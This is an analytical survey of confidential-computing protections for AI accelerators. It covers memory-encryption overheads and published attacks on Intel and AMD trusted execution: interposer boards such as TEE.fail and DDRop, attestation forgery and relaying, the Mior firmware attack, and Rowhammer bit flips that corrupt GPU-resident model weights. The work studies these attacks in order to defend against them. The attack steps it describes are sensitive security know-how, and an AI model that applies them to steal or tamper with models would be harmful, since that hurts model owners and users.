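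Data arrives in blocks of up to one kilobyte, each with a unique number and an integrity tag. The cipher engine checks the tag, and the program on the IPU checks the number to catch replayed or reordered blocks.

The IPU doesn't need to encrypt its working memory, because all of it, about 900 megabytes, is on the chip. This memory also responds in a fixed time, so the host can measure how long a whole batch takes but not how long each layer takes. Layer timings could help reveal the model's architecture.

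The additions took up less than 1 percent of the chip. Vaswani and colleagues measured how much they slowed training on three small image classifiers. Protection added about 34 seconds to the training of both the smallest and the largest, an increase of 58 percent for the smallest and 3 percent for the largest, which went from 1,089 to 1,123 seconds. Almost all of the extra time went into starting and ending the protected session, and encryption during the run caused 4 percent of it. The added time would be negligible in a training run that lasts days.

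The design suits large language models less well. A model with eight billion 8-bit weights would need the memory of at least nine IPUs, but the prototype's software supported only one, and the prototype did not encrypt the links between IPUs. Each cipher engine can also hold only 16 keys at a time, so a service with many users would need a trusted server to collect their requests and re-encrypt them under fewer keys before they reach the IPU. The service would then rely on a trusted processor again, though a small one that could be in a separate machine.

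The prototype was also physically vulnerable because its root of trust was a separate STM32 microcontroller, and an attacker could tap the wires between it and the IPU. Vaswani and colleagues proposed moving the root of trust onto the IPU and encrypting the links in a later generation. They described the work as experimental and far from ready for production.

### AMD, Amazon and Microsoft

AMD's design is closer to NVIDIA's. Its MI455X GPU, whose launch date AMD lists as July 23, 2026, works in racks of 72. AMD's white paper on the chip describes a built-in root of trust, attestation and a TEE with "Trusted I/O". For its processors, AMD offers SEV-TIO, its version of the direct access to private memory that NVIDIA's customers were still waiting for in August 2026.

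A virtual machine's protected area can span several GPUs, and the links between them can encrypt their traffic with AES-GCM. This encryption is optional, so a customer needs to check that the operator has turned it on.

AMD is less clear about whether the GPU's memory is encrypted. An AMD brochure lists "memory encryption" among the rack's security features, which could refer to memory on the processors, the GPUs or both. The white paper describes the GPU's 432 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in detail without mentioning encryption, so the feature in the brochure may well cover only the processors' memory.

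The MI455X has launched, but these descriptions of its features come from AMD, with no measurements of performance overhead or independent tests. The launch also doesn't mean that customers can already rent the GPU in confidential mode.

Amazon and Microsoft also design accelerators, named Trainium and Maia respectively. Microsoft has committed to building Caliptra into its own cloud chips, and Apple names Amazon's Nitro attestation as one of the few existing ways to check what software a cloud server runs. Caliptra and Nitro attestation help a customer identify firmware or software, but neither by itself hides an accelerator's memory from the host or encrypts its links. A customer would have to ask about those protections for the particular chip and service.

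| Design | Accelerator inside the protected area? | Accelerator's memory encrypted? | Who must be trusted? | Can outsiders inspect the software? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple PCC, own servers | Yes, with the whole server | Not specified | Apple | Yes, mostly as compiled code, up to 90 days after logging |
| Apple PCC on Google Cloud | Yes | Not if the GPUs use high-bandwidth memory | Apple, Google, NVIDIA and Intel | Apple says its transparency requirement still applies |
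| Google Private AI Compute | Yes, through the hardened TPU platform | Not specified for TPUs | Google and AMD | Only hashes in public; auditors needed internal access in 2025 |
| Graphcore IPU prototype | Yes, without the host processor | No; the memory is on the chip | Graphcore and the compiler | The parties can review the training program and compile it themselves |
| AMD MI455X | Yes, with a confidential virtual machine | Unclear | AMD and the software in the virtual machine | AMD describes its ROCm software as open; unclear for firmware |

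## What does it cost to encrypt an accelerator's working memory?

Graphcore's IPU can leave its memory unencrypted because all of it is on the chip. Most other accelerators keep weights and intermediate results in separate memory chips (DRAM), and someone who taps the wires to those chips could read or change the data. Encryption alone adds fairly little overhead. Detecting data that an attacker has altered or replaced with an old copy adds more, because the chip has to read and write extra records along with the data. Tong, Lee and colleagues note that protection mainly adds memory traffic.

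### What full protection requires

Memory encryption often uses counter mode, in which the chip must never reuse a keystream. A model in flash rarely changes, but a chip rewrites parts of its working memory all the time. It therefore gives each block of memory, usually 64 bytes, a version number that goes up at every write:

- keystream = AES(key, address and version number)
- stored block = data XOR keystream
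- tag = keyed hash of the stored block, its address and its version number

The address gives each block its own keystream, and the version number gives the same block a new one each time the chip writes it. The chip can calculate the keystream while it waits for the data to arrive, so decryption adds little delay. The chip uses the tag to detect whether anyone has altered the block or moved it to another address. It can also detect an old copy if it knows the current version number.

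A conventional processor has too many version numbers to keep on the chip. If it stores them in DRAM, an attacker can restore an old block together with its old tag and version number. A freshness tree, also called a Merkle tree, prevents this. The chip groups the version numbers into nodes and gives each node its own version number and tag. It then groups the nodes' version numbers into higher nodes, repeating this up to a single top node that never leaves the chip. An attacker who restores an old node must also restore every node above it, including the top one, which they can't reach.

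With 64 version numbers per node, 16 gigabytes of memory needs about 4.2 million nodes at the lowest level, and 65,536, 1,024, 16 and 1 at the levels above. In the worst case, reading a 64-byte block takes five extra reads, one for the tag and one for a node at each of the four levels in DRAM. Caches avoid most of these reads for ordinary programs, which often reuse data. They help less with a neural network, which streams through its weights and doesn't need them again until the next pass. Lee, Kim and colleagues found in *TNPU* that this kind of protection slowed two simulated NPUs by an average of 21.1 and 17.3 percent. The worst of their 14 workloads took 63.2 percent longer.

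Intel limited the protected memory in the first version of SGX, its enclave technology, to 128 megabytes because of the integrity tree's overhead. It later dropped the tree on servers so that SGX could cover far more memory.

### How much traffic the tags add

An 8-byte tag for every 64-byte block adds 8 ÷ 64 = 12.5 percent to memory traffic, not counting version numbers. Larger blocks reduce this overhead considerably.

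| Data covered by one 8-byte tag | Extra traffic |
|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 12.5% |
| 512 bytes | 1.6% |
| 4,096 bytes | 0.2% |

*SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the first figure in a simulation of Google's first TPU, where tags for 64-byte blocks added 12.51 percent to memory traffic. A 7-byte version number for each block brings the calculated total to 23.4 percent. With a freshness tree as well, the total increase in the simulation was 30 percent.

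Large blocks can make the chip read more data than it needs, because it has to read a whole block to check any part of it. If it needs 64 bytes from a 4,096-byte block, it reads 64 times that amount. In the same simulation, 512-byte blocks slowed the TPU by 4.3 percent, although their tags should add only 1.6 percent to the traffic. The blocks did not match the tiles in which the chip processes its data, which probably explains part of the difference.

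### Calculating version numbers from the schedule

Unlike a processor, a neural accelerator can usually predict which memory a program will write to next, because the compiler fixes the order of reads and writes before the model runs. *MGX* (2020) proposed using this predictability to give one version number to a whole array of data instead of one to each block, and to calculate that number from the accelerator's progress instead of storing it in DRAM.

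The weights are the easiest case. They don't change during inference, so one constant version number is enough for all of them.

Intermediate results change, but in a regular pattern. Suppose a layer combines two input channels into three output channels, and the chip has room for only one output tile at a time. It adds the first input's contribution to each of the three output tiles and writes them to DRAM, then does the same for the second input. The version numbers are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. If each channel consists of four tiles, the sequence occurs four times, once for each position. Shrivastava and Sarangi (2022), in *Seculator*, found that common schedules all fit one formula:

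(1^η, 2^η, …, κ^η)^ρ

Here 1^η means the number 1 written η times, κ is the highest version, and ρ is the number of times the whole sequence occurs. In the example, η = 3, κ = 2 and ρ = 4. A small counting circuit can generate the sequence from these three numbers, so the chip needs neither a stored table nor a tree. The circuit takes up about 1 percent of the design's added security hardware.

*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) keeps counters on the accelerator. One records how many inputs the chip has received, and another how many times it has written intermediate results for the current input. When the chip reads those results back, the untrusted host supplies the version number to expect. If the number is wrong, the chip decrypts the data to nonsense. The data stays secret whatever the host does, because no GuardNN instruction can output secrets as plaintext.

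The researchers built a working FPGA prototype with encryption but no tags. Each encryption engine added 8.2 percent to the design's logic, and the prototype needed three. The overhead should be much lower on a dedicated chip. They estimated that enough engines for Google's first TPU would add 0.3 percent to its area and 1.8 percent to its power use.

**TNPU** is for chips whose processor and NPU share memory, as in a phone. Software in an enclave on the processor keeps a table with one version number for each tensor (an array of numbers, such as a layer's output). While the NPU works on part of a tensor, the software gives each tile its own number, then merges these into one when all the tiles have reached the same version. The table needs at most 7.5 kilobytes, so a conventional integrity tree can protect it with little overhead.

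TNPU still has a tag for every 64-byte block. It performed 10.0 and 7.5 percent better than full tree protection on the two simulated NPUs, but was roughly 9 to 10 percent slower than with no protection. Removing the tree eliminated about half the slowdown, and the tags probably account for most of the rest.

**Securator**, the later name of Shrivastava and Sarangi's design, replaces the stored tags with one check per layer. The chip calculates a tag for each block it writes and combines all the tags by XOR. It does the same when it reads the blocks back, and the two results must match. Suppose three blocks have tags 5, 9 and 3, which combine by XOR to 15. Reading them in another order also gives 15. If an attacker alters the second block and its tag becomes 10, the result is 12 and the check fails.

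XOR gives the same result in any order, so an attacker could swap two blocks unnoticed if the tags depended only on their contents. Securator prevents this by including each block's position, layer and version in its tag. But the chip finishes the check only after the next layer has read everything, so it may compute with altered data before it detects the change and then have to discard the results.

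### Matching the tags to the tiles

A convolutional layer slides a small window across an image, so neighbouring tiles share their edges. The next layer may also divide the same data into tiles of a different size. As a result, the chip reads and checks some data several times, so the fastest schedule without protection may be a poor choice with it. *SecureLoop* (Lee, Yan and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that accounts for this extra work and found schedules up to 33.2 percent faster than those from conventional tools. In MIT EECS's *Accelerating AI tasks while preserving data security*, Yan said that researchers had wrongly expected cryptography to make little difference to accelerator design trade-offs.

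SeDA combines tile-sized blocks with a single check per layer, as in Securator. On simulated versions of Google's first TPU and a Samsung phone NPU, it slowed 13 workloads by less than 1 percent on average. Memory traffic rose by 0.12 percent on the TPU and 0.03 percent on the phone NPU.

SeDA is also designed to save chip area. AES produces 16 bytes of keystream at a time, so Securator uses four AES engines for a 64-byte block. SeDA uses one engine and creates the other keystreams by XORing that engine's output with the round keys, the internal keys that AES derives from the main key. As a result, the added area hardly grows with memory speed.

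This shortcut looks less secure than ordinary counter mode. In the basic version, the difference between two keystreams in a block depends only on the round keys, so it is the same in every block. Neural networks contain many zeros, which makes their data easier to guess. An attacker who correctly guesses two pieces of data in one block would learn something about every other block, and perhaps about the key. The paper's claim to match the security of several engines is therefore doubtful. The savings from fewer tags don't depend on this shortcut.

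*Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) extends SeDA. It keeps the single engine but combines the round keys in more ways, and its security argument still considers each keystream separately. It also sizes the block of data each tag covers to fit consecutive layers. If one layer uses tiles 12 rows high, the next uses tiles 8 rows high, and the two overlap by 4 rows, the block height is the greatest common divisor of the overlap (4) and the rows left in each tile (8 and 4). Blocks of 4 rows fit both layers exactly. The slowdown is the same as SeDA's, and memory accesses use less than 1.6 percent more energy, compared with about 30 percent more for tree-based protection.

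*Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (Xuan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents Seculor, which changes only the schedule, not the encryption hardware. It divides data into blocks along the tile boundaries of both the previous layer and the current one, so that the chip checks each block once. In one example, reading a tile takes 48 data reads and 2 tag reads if the blocks follow the previous layer's tiles. SecureLoop, which cuts the tiles into thin slices, needs 24 data reads and 3 tag reads, and Seculor needs 20 and 2.

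Seculor's average improvement of 50.2 percent is over a slice-based protected design, not an unprotected chip. The figure seems to measure the reduction in the delay that protection adds rather than in total running time. Seculor ran only 2.2 to 8.9 percent faster than the slice-based design on a chip with a 64-kilobyte buffer.

### How far the results apply

| Design | Tested on | Workloads | Slowdown compared with no protection |
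|---|---|---|---|
| GuardNN, encryption only | FPGA prototype | Four image classifiers | 0.2 to 3.1% |
| GuardNN with tags | Simulated TPU v1 | Nine networks | Probably about 5% |
| TNPU | Two simulated NPUs | 14 networks | About 9 to 10% |
| Securator | Simulated NPU with 1,024 computing units | Five image classifiers | About 5 to 10% |
| SeDA and its successor | Simulated TPU v1 and phone NPU | 13 networks | Under 1% |
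| Seculor | Simulated chip with 168 computing units | Three image classifiers | Not given; compared with other protected designs |

The figures for TNPU and Securator are estimates based on their published gains over other designs. Hua and colleagues report an average overhead of "1.05%" for GuardNN with tags, but this looks like a mistake for 1.05 times, which their table gives for one of the networks.

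Almost all of these results come from simulations, and the choice of chip and settings can change them greatly. In Shrivastava and Sarangi's simulation, GuardNN was 44 percent slower than an unprotected chip, rather than 5 percent. Shrivastava and Sarangi used a tag for every 64 bytes, whereas Hua and colleagues matched the tags to the 512-byte pieces that their accelerator writes. Shrivastava and Sarangi's simulated chip also had 240 kilobytes of on-chip buffer instead of 24 megabytes, so it probably had to use DRAM more often. The slowdowns in the table are therefore a poor guide to which design is best.

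Large language models use memory differently from image classifiers. To generate one token for a single user, the chip reads nearly all of the model's weights but does little calculation with each. A model with eight billion 8-bit weights needs about 8 gigabytes of reads per token, which takes 1 millisecond at 8 terabytes a second. A tag for every 64 bytes raises this to 1.125 milliseconds, so generation time grows almost in proportion to the extra traffic. When the chip processes a long prompt, it uses each weight it reads for many tokens at once. Calculation then takes most of the time, so the same tags may barely slow the chip.

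In *SecNPU*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested ten language models with 1.1 to 9 billion weights on a simulated TPU v1. Their design made inference 13.3 percent slower than no protection and added 1.63 percent to the chip's area. A TNPU-style design was 70.9 percent slower. That comparison is somewhat unfair to TNPU, which is designed for a processor and NPU on the same chip. SecNPU is for an NPU with its own memory, where every check that involves the processor crosses a slower link.

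SecNPU reduces the wait for the first token by transferring the tags while the chip processes the prompt, when the memory is less busy. It verifies them afterwards, so the first token may depend on weights that the chip has not yet checked.

Language models also make schedules less predictable, because the key-value cache grows with each token and a conversation's length isn't known at compile time. Seculor leaves variable lengths to future work. The weights are still simple to handle because they keep the same version number throughout.

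None of these designs protects against power or radio measurements. Most also leave memory addresses visible, and the pattern of addresses can reveal a model's architecture. Shrivastava and Sarangi propose hiding the true size of the layers by padding them with meaningless data, which takes extra time.

### Why data-centre GPUs leave on-package memory unencrypted

NVIDIA leaves the high-bandwidth memory of its data-centre GPUs unencrypted because it considers tapping the wires inside the package impractical. Jain and colleagues instead cited speed as the reason for leaving memory unencrypted. Speed is a good argument against full protection, but a weaker one against encryption alone, which adds no memory traffic.

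Xuan and colleagues list a fast AES engine that has 78,800 logic gates and encrypts 16 bytes per clock cycle. At 1 gigahertz, a GPU whose memory moves 8 terabytes a second would need roughly 500 of these engines. Together they would have about 39 million gates, which is very little on a chip with more than 100 billion transistors. Power is the larger concern. At the listed 165 picojoules per 16 bytes, the engines would use about 80 watts at full speed. Newer manufacturing technology should reduce this, but encryption would still add heat to a GPU that already draws about a kilowatt.

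Tags and freshness would add much more overhead. On a GPU with 432 gigabytes of memory, like AMD's MI455X, a tag for every 64 bytes would occupy 48 gigabytes. Tags for 4,096-byte blocks would need less than 1 gigabyte, but some GPU programs read small pieces of memory in an unpredictable order. For the same reason, the GPU can't always calculate version numbers from a schedule. It would need either a tree or help from the software, which would then become part of the trusted computing base.

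Encrypting the GPU's memory adds little protection against attackers A and B, because the GPU's access controls already keep them out, and anyone who got past those controls might receive decrypted data anyway. Encryption matters against attacker D. Gu and colleagues think that probing the package would probably destroy the chip, but an operator with thousands of GPUs can afford to lose some to obtain weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Thiergart and colleagues' draft for SL5 calls for protection even under physical attack. Encryption would also let the GPU erase a customer's data by deleting a key instead of wiping the whole memory.

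For now, an attacker with physical access can more easily target the server's ordinary memory, which sits in sockets and can hold the same weights and prompts. Until that memory is safe from interposers, encrypting the GPU's memory would improve security only slightly for most customers. If the server's memory becomes safe, encrypting GPU memory without integrity tags would be a sensible next step for the most valuable models.

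## Can the protection be broken through the host processor?

To steal a model from a protected NVIDIA GPU, an attacker can break into the confidential virtual machine that controls the GPU, which runs on the server's Intel or AMD processor, instead of attacking the GPU itself. The TEE.fail researchers, quoted by SecurityWeek, describe these virtual machines as the trust anchor of NVIDIA's GPU protection.

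Some attacks on the processor expose the virtual machines running on one server. Others let the attacker forge attestation reports, which is usually worse, because a model's owner may then send the decryption key to an unprotected machine anywhere.

### Two gaps in server memory encryption

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines, explains that the encryption engines sit in the processor's memory controllers. Data is plaintext in the processor's caches and encrypted on the wires to the DRAM. Each virtual machine has its own key. The engine also mixes in the memory address, so the same data is encrypted differently at different addresses. But if a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same. This is called deterministic encryption, and Intel's server processors use it too.

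In a toy version, the chip multiplies a value by 7, adds 3 times the address and keeps the last two digits.

| Value | Stored at address 20 | Stored at address 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 70 |
| 2 | 74 | 77 |
| 3 | 81 | 84 |

Suppose a program writes the digits of a secret number to address 20, one after another, and someone watching the wires records 81, 67, 81, 74. The observer can tell that the first and third digits are equal without knowing the formula. If the observer has also seen the program write 1, 2 and 3 to that address in a known order, they can match each recorded value to its digit and find that the secret is 3132.

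Real chips encrypt 16 bytes at a time, which makes too many possible blocks to list, but the attacker only needs to list the values that the program is likely to write. Programmers usually protect secret keys with "constant-time" code, whose running time doesn't depend on the key, but *Obelix* (2025) notes that such code is particularly vulnerable to this kind of attack.

The other gap is that the processor doesn't check whether data is current. If a program replaces the 3 at address 20 with a 2 but an attacker blocks the write, the memory still contains 81. The processor decrypts this to 3 and has no version number to show that the value is out of date. Intel's and AMD's current designs don't detect replay, although Asad and Grunseid counted it among the kinds of tampering that server hardware detects.

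The first version of Intel's SGX had neither gap, because it used a freshness tree and mixed a changing number into every write. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that dropping this protection let Intel increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes on consumer chips to 1 terabyte on servers.

### Attacks with a board on the memory bus

Since 2025, researchers have published four attacks that exploit these gaps with an interposer placed between a memory module and its socket. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

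| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Records encrypted data | Under $1,000 | Extracts an Intel SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Redirects memory addresses | $50 | Corrupts or replays memory on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Records encrypted data | Under $1,000 | Extracts Intel attestation keys and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
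| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | Blocks writes | $159 in parts | Reads protected memory and forges attestation on Intel TDX |

WireTap's equipment slowed the memory traffic enough to record it, and the attack extracted a server's attestation key within 45 minutes, SecurityWeek reports. The researchers then used a forged attestation report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data private in SGX enclaves. The network sent them the secret from which its nodes derive their shared keys, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual.

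Battering RAM changes the traffic instead of only recording it. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the processor's checks. When the attacker later flips a switch, the interposer redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to the attack's website, quoted by The Hacker News (2025). The attacker can then copy encrypted data and put it back later.

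TEE.fail extended WireTap's method to DDR5 memory, which is used by the processors that host confidential virtual machines for current GPUs. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for observing memory traffic at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated second-hand analysers. It could observe only one of a server's 16 or more memory channels, so they modified the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel.

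Chuang and colleagues mainly targeted the key that certifies a processor's attestation reports. A signing program handles its secret number a few bits at a time, and for each group of bits it fetches one entry from a precomputed table. A group of five bits, for instance, has 32 possible values, so a dictionary of 32 encrypted entries is enough to identify which entry the program fetched and therefore what the five bits were. The researchers recovered an Intel key from a single signing operation on a fully updated server with the highest trust status. With that key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report.

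AMD had tried to block such dictionaries with "ciphertext hiding", which stops the hypervisor software from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory but does not stop a probe on the wires. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine with ciphertext hiding turned on.

### Borrowing a GPU's attestation report

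A customer who rents a protected GPU normally asks for two reports, one from the virtual machine and one from the GPU. With an extracted Intel key, an attacker can forge the first report for an ordinary virtual machine. The GPU's key is still secret, so the attacker can't forge the second report, but can use one from a genuine GPU elsewhere.

The GPU's report identifies the GPU and its firmware but not the virtual machine that uses it. Software in a genuine virtual machine requests the report from its own GPU, but a fake virtual machine can forward the customer's challenge to a protected GPU in another computer and return that GPU's report. Both reports pass, and the customer's model and prompts then go to a machine whose owner can read everything.

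Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on dstack, software from Phala for running applications in TDX. They passed NVIDIA's attestation with a GPU report from a different computer while two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, ran without any protection.

Binding the GPU's report to one virtual machine would prevent this attack, but probably wouldn't protect the customer's data. The driver in the virtual machine holds the keys for the GPU link, so an attacker with a forged processor report could attach a genuine GPU to the fake virtual machine and read the data there. The attacker would only need to own or rent the GPU.

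### DDRop: making writes disappear

DDR5 sends commands in a new format that blocks Battering RAM's address trick. In *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), an interposer instead makes the memory module reject a write as faulty and hides the error message from the processor. The old data stays in place, still decrypts correctly and looks current.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first interposer attack on DDR5 memory that interferes with the traffic rather than only recording it. The interposer board works at full memory speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the traffic, which made it easier to notice. Someone can install the board in minutes and the rest of the attack runs in software, so one visit by a technician could let an operator carry out the attack for as long as the board stays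 in the server. The parts cost $159 at a quantity of ten, excluding research and labour.

The attack on Intel TDX targets page tables, which determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. Intel's trusted firmware manages these tables and fills each new one with empty entries. DDRop blocks those writes, so the table keeps entries the attacker prepared earlier. The attacker's own virtual machine can then read and write any physical address in the server.

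De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access in two ways:

- **Reading a customer's data.** They overwrote the setting that forbids debugging of the customer's virtual machine. The attacker doesn't have the customer's key, so the new value decrypts to random bits and turns debugging on only half the time. With repeated attempts, the chance of success would pass 96 percent after five. The hypervisor can then copy the machine's memory as plaintext and restore the original setting, leaving its attestation unchanged.
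- **Forging a report.** They started a malicious virtual machine of their own and replaced the record of its starting software with that of a trusted one. The processor then signed a valid report with the false record, and nobody had to extract a key.

Intel offers an optional "cryptographic integrity" mode that adds tags to the encrypted memory. It prevents one virtual machine from tampering with data encrypted under another's key, which blocks the attack on the debug setting. Customers who turn it on are still exposed to fake machines, because the forger changes data belonging to their own virtual machine.

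### Breaking AMD's protection with software

Mior, an attack by researchers at ETH Zurich, needs no interposer. At start-up, a small security processor inside AMD's processors fills in a table of who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. This table stops the hypervisor from changing a confidential virtual machine's memory.

According to *Mior* (2026), the attack changes the routing inside the chip so that the security processor's reads and writes go to a device the attacker controls instead of to DRAM. The researchers used a graphics card. They believe the security processor reads the values back to check them, and the card could return the expected values. Start-up finished without an error, but part of the real table was never set up.

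The hypervisor could then rewrite the protections, turn on debugging and use the security processor's debug commands to read and change a virtual machine's memory. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports success in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, the researchers copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, and the malicious machine's attestation reports then described the harmless software.

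Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the server's boot firmware, both of which AMD tells customers not to trust. It also requires a PCIe device, which an AI server already has in its GPUs. The researchers tested one AMD Zen 5 processor. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be vulnerable, but they could not test those chips because they had no way to change the boot firmware.

Other attacks from 2026 suggest that Mior isn't an isolated mistake. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) changes a setting so that AMD's security processor ignores newer data in the main processor's caches and works on outdated values from DRAM. The hypervisor can use the difference to turn on debugging. This attack requires only the hypervisor, and it worked every time on Zen 4 and Zen 5. *SKYFALL* describes a way to read leftover data from the processor's cache and uses it to recover a disk-encryption key from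 a test virtual machine.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on an older AMD processor, EPYC Milan, that extracts the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. As with TEE.fail, the attacker gets signing keys that work away from the original machine, but this attack doesn't require buying an interposer.

### Are these attacks within the promised protection?

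AMD treats attacks such as Staleus as flaws in its product and issues fixes. For TEE.fail, an attack on the memory bus, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks. Intel (2025) responded similarly to WireTap and Battering RAM, which also target the memory bus, and pointed to a 2021 publication stating that its server memory encryption has no integrity or replay protection against physical attackers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as the newer processors affected.

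De Meulemeester and colleagues reply, much as Schneier did, that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. They say a technician or contractor could install the board, someone could tamper with a server during delivery, or a government could compel access.

The Ritual developer's survey partly supports the makers. Large cloud companies have armed guards and biometric locks, and installing an interposer involves several people who might leave traces or talk. A government with legal power over a provider might find it easier to go through the provider's lawyers. The survey also quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who thinks confidential computing is meant to make compelled disclosure "technically too expensive". If so, the fall in equipment costs from $170,000 to $159 matters a great deal, although access to the building still costs far more than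 the board.

The makers are honest about what the encryption can do, but they leave out a danger to customers of even the most careful provider. As in the diversion attacks on attested TLS, an attacker can break the protection of a server at home and use its key against customers elsewhere, unless those customers check more than the attestation report.

### What fixes are available?

Chipmakers can fix the software attacks. AMD lists security firmware for Mior and microcode (low-level instructions inside the processor) for Skyfall, both dated August 12, 2026. It planned to give server makers further firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Customers receive these updates through the company that made their server, so some machines will stay vulnerable longer than others.

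Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change the memory encryption engine in its current processors. Programmers can still make a dictionary useless by storing a counter beside each piece of secret data, so the encrypted block changes with every write. A comment under Schneier's article quotes a proposal to add a 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data. This doubles the memory required, which is acceptable for a signing key but not for a 70-gigabyte model. Counters also don't protect against DDRop, because an old counter still decrypts correctly along with the old data.

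**Proof of location.** If the hardware can't withstand physical attacks, customers can at least insist on a machine in a known data centre. In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach call evidence of such a location "Proof of Cloud" and compare two designs for providing it.

Under Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, the processor generates an identifier when a provider installs it, and the provider signs a statement that this identifier belongs to its inventory. Later attestation reports from the processor include the identifier, and the customer checks that it matches the one in the provider's statement. A factory reset produces a new identifier, so reports forged under the old one no longer match a current statement.

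DCEA, from the blockchain research company Flashbots, adds evidence from a TPM, a separate security chip in the server. The TPM and the virtual machine record some of the same measurements, which ties the virtual machine to that server. Limits on response time expose reports forwarded over long distances. Unlike Intel's design, DCEA also checks the hypervisor, but it is harder to integrate.

Both designs rely on the provider's inventory, so a server that a dishonest employee takes home can keep passing the check until its endorsement expires or the provider updates its records. An alliance also called Proof of Cloud sends people to confirm who controls a particular machine, but the Ritual developer doubts in the survey that checking processors one by one can work on a large scale.

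When that survey appeared in 2026, Microsoft's Azure provided a signed statement that a confidential virtual machine was running in its cloud. Google's standard confidential virtual machines lacked such a statement, though Google was reportedly working on one, and tools for Intel's design had not yet shipped. All the blockchain networks that published a response to WireTap and TEE.fail either already restricted who could join or added restrictions afterwards.

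None of this protects a customer from the provider that signs the proof, so the insider attacks and compelled access that De Meulemeester and colleagues describe remain a danger.

**Restoring freshness.** A version number in every encrypted block would defeat the dictionaries, and a freshness tree would detect the writes that DDRop suppresses. *TEE Anchor* considers a hardware fix unrealistic for now, since the consumer version of SGX had this protection and Intel discontinued it, partly because the protection reduced speed.

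Server-sized memory adds little to the worst-case number of extra reads. With 64 version numbers per node, a tree for 1 terabyte has only one more level in DRAM than a tree for 16 gigabytes, so the worst case rises from five extra reads to six. The frequency of those reads when many programs share the processor's caches is a larger problem.

A chip maker could reduce the overhead by checking freshness only for the most sensitive data, such as page tables, launch measurements and attestation keys. That would stop the forgeries that let one compromised server threaten customers everywhere. Weights and prompts in ordinary protected memory would still be open to replay attacks and, unless they had their own changing version numbers, to dictionary attacks.

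## Can an attacker change a model's weights while it runs?

The attacks on the host processor mostly aim to steal a model or the keys that protect it. An attacker could instead change the model's weights, so that the service keeps running but gives wrong or dangerous answers. Changing the stored file is risky, because the server may verify it before loading. But once the weights are in the GPU's memory, most systems never check them again.

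Someone who controls the server can overwrite the weights directly. A customer who only shares the GPU can't, but on some cards they can flip individual bits in other people's data by exploiting a memory-chip weakness called Rowhammer.

### How Rowhammer works

DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. To read any part of a row, the chip must open the whole row, which slightly disturbs the charge in the rows next to it. The chip regularly restores the charge in every row, at least every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, a type of memory common on graphics cards. If a program opens the same row often enough before its neighbours are restored, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Access controls don't prevent this because the program never accesses the row it damages.

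Researchers have known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. GPU memory seemed harder to attack because it responds more slowly and refreshes its rows more often. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to use Rowhammer to flip bits on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. This workstation card has 48 GB of GDDR6, and cloud companies also rent it out. The attacking program had to open a row at least 12,300 times between two refreshes. By running many threads in parallel, it opened several rows about 500,000 times in total in that period.

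The attack needed several rows because the memory has a built-in defence, which detects rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. The defence can track only a few rows at a time, so an attacker can overload it with decoy rows.

### What one bit does to a weight

Many models store their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction:

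value = ± 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction ÷ 1,024)

A weight of 0.5 is stored with an exponent of 14 and a fraction of 0. The effect of flipping a bit depends on which bit it is.

| Bit that flips | Exponent afterwards | New value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 01110 (14) | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 01110 (14) | 0.5005 |
| Highest fraction bit | 01110 (14) | 0.75 |
| Sign | 01110 (14) | −0.5 |
| Second exponent bit | 00110 (6) | 0.002 |
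| Top exponent bit | 11110 (30) | 32,768 |

The top exponent bit is 0 in any weight between −1 and 1, and flipping it multiplies nearly any such weight by 65,536. A layer adds up many products of weights and inputs, so one enormous product can dominate the sum. Models with 8-bit integer weights should be less sensitive to a single flip, because the magnitude of each weight can't exceed 128 steps.

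Lin and colleagues tried this on five image classifiers, with attacker and victim taking turns on the same A6000. They had searched four memory banks and found eight weak cells, four of which they used in the attack. A weak cell stays in the same place, so they moved the model in memory up to 50 times to put a different weight on it. This took about half an hour per model.

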